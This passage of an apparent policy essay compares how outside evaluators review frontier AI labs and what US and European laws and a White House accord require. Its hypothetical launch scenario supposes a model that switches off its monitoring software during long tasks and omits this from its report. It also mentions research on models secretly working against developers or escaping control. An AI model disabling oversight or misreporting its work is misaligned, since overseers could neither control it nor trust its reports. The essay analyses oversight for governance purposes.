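| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
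| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's pilot with the company lasts six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

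Apollo's limit on using what staff say could matter a great deal. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test to meet a launch date, Apollo must find proof elsewhere or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

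Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

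Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often also approves the individual members of each team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support much of the magazine's objection. thezvi welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI has so far provided useful research access, but this falls well short of what Altman promised.

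### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's largest arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up evaluation work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it said there that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

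Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the requirements for evaluators, including owning no shares in the company they evaluate. Clubic's account of the list includes freedom from financial or operational dependence, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to its *Featured Research* page. An evaluator that takes no fee can still fear losing the access it needs to evaluate models.

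### What the laws require

The safety chapter of the European code of practice comes closest to protecting testing time. It gives at least 20 business days as guidance on an appropriate length, so a shorter test does not automatically break the code. The chapter also commits companies to having adequate staff, though it sets no number, to bringing in independent outside evaluators in most cases, and to not punishing staff who give regulators information about serious risks.

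Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, binds any company that offers such models in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to demand that it restrict or withdraw a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The framework must cover how the company uses outside assessors, but the act does not require it to hire any. The act also sets no minimum testing period or staffing level, so a company could follow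 its framework with three testers and one week of testing.

The act's strongest provisions for reviewers protect whistleblowers. A company may not punish employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Outside evaluators are not on the list of protected recipients, so the act would not clearly protect an OpenAI engineer who told METR more than the company allowed, even though embedded evaluation depends on such conversations.

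New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. The New York act sets no minimum review period or number of staff either. The state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public.

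Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor can ask whether a company ran the tests it promised, which might discourage the company from skipping them. But with major releases about 110 days apart, three models could reach customers between audits.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If he wins, companies will have a financial reason to listen to their reviewers, even without rules about staffing.

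### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so no company can be fined for breaking it.

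The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But the accord asks for less than Altman had promised. A company can satisfy a pledge to have its safety controls independently assessed with a six-week project, whereas the "employee-like access" Altman promised implies a lasting presence.

### Objections to outside review

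Outside evaluators may not be able to review AI companies adequately. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. Three researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

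More staff would help with the volume of material, but would not solve the problem Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Nobody has rules for this risk comparable to those an accountant uses to check a balance sheet. Her objection applies much less to simpler questions, such as how many days a test lasted, whether anyone overruled the tester, or whether a monitoring system was switched on. Answering these requires no new science, and they are also the questions that matter most for schedule pressure.

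Audit requirements may favour large companies, because an audit costs a small firm nearly as much as a big one. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. California's revenue threshold mostly solves this problem by sparing small firms the heaviest duties. Companies just above the threshold still face it, and they may also struggle to hire evaluators when a few organisations are working for all the market leaders.

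Domestic limits could also help foreign rivals. Amodei's support for slowing down depends partly on authoritarian states not building powerful AI first. The European rules avoid some of this problem because they apply to every company selling in the EU, wherever it is based. A minimum testing period also need not delay a launch by its full length, since a company can test a nearly finished model while it prepares other parts of the release. Limits on training or internal use are more open to the objection, because a foreign company that sells nothing in Europe or the United States would escape them altogether.

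Finally, an auditor may want to please a client who can hire someone else next year. Tom's Hardware reports that critics of Anthropic's plan point to similar conflicts of interest in accounting, and that some want governments to do the evaluations. Pooled funding would remove much of the problem if the pool also chose the evaluators, but if each company still picked its own, evaluators would still have a reason to please it. The FDA's record suggests that deadlines could also affect government reviewers.

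### A serious fault three days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday a reviewer finds that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it during long tasks, and leaves this out of its report. Fixing the fault would take a month. The company's leaders can postpone the launch under any of these arrangements. The table shows what could happen if they don't want to.

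| Arrangement | Before Thursday | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator on METR's terms at Anthropic | Warns the company's leaders | Publishes its view without needing approval, after redactions |
| Embedded assessor at OpenAI | Warns the company's leaders, if the fault is within its agreed subject | Publishes after redactions, with limits that vary by assessor |
| European code and AI Act | Company must judge the risk again before going ahead | Commission can demand withdrawal and impose a large fine |
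| California | Reviewer can alert the attorney general with legal protection | State can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company hid the fault in its published summary |
| New York, from 2027 | Reviewer can alert the state | Company must report a serious incident within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Nothing specific to this launch | Auditor may find the problem within a year |
| White House accord | Board committee or auditor can object, if someone tells them | No legal penalty |

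California's incident reporting requirement would probably not help. Under the act, a model's deception of its developer is reportable only when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, so a fault the reviewer found in such a test would not qualify. Even if the incident did qualify, the company would have 15 days to report it, and the launch is in three days.

The size of the penalty matters too. If a month's delay costs the company $50 million in lost customers, as in the invented example of skipped safety testing, a $1 million fine will not persuade it to wait. Under the AI Act, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million. A fine that large might persuade it, if its leaders thought the Commission was likely to discover the fault and prove a breach.

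Publicity could work faster than a fine. If an evaluator tells a company's leaders before a launch that it will describe a fault in its next report, they have a reason to delay the launch, particularly if the company has just been in the news for a safety failure. But the report takes weeks, and the company may expect people to have lost interest in the launch by then.

### The power to block a model

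None of these arrangements lets anyone outside the company block a model's release. California came close to allowing this in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

In aviation and spaceflight, people outside the programme have held this power. The FAA must approve an airliner before it carries passengers, and after the Columbia accident NASA's technical authority could refuse a waiver that the Shuttle's managers wanted. Both bodies had detailed technical requirements to apply. A regulator that had to declare an AI model safe would immediately face Cotra's objection, and might either approve everything or rely on judgements that nobody could check.

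Outside evaluators would need much less science to delay a model's release than to approve it. For example, an embedded evaluator who documented a serious fault could trigger an automatic hold of 20 business days without having to prove that the model was dangerous. During the hold, the company would have to fix the fault or publish its reasons for going ahead. False alarms would be expensive, so a company would need a quick way to appeal to someone other than its own leaders. The rule would also have to cover every major developer.

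In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He wants companies to wait a fixed period before using a new model to build the next one. A fixed wait has a practical advantage over a veto because it applies even if nobody objects, so reviewers would have time whether or not they had found a problem yet.
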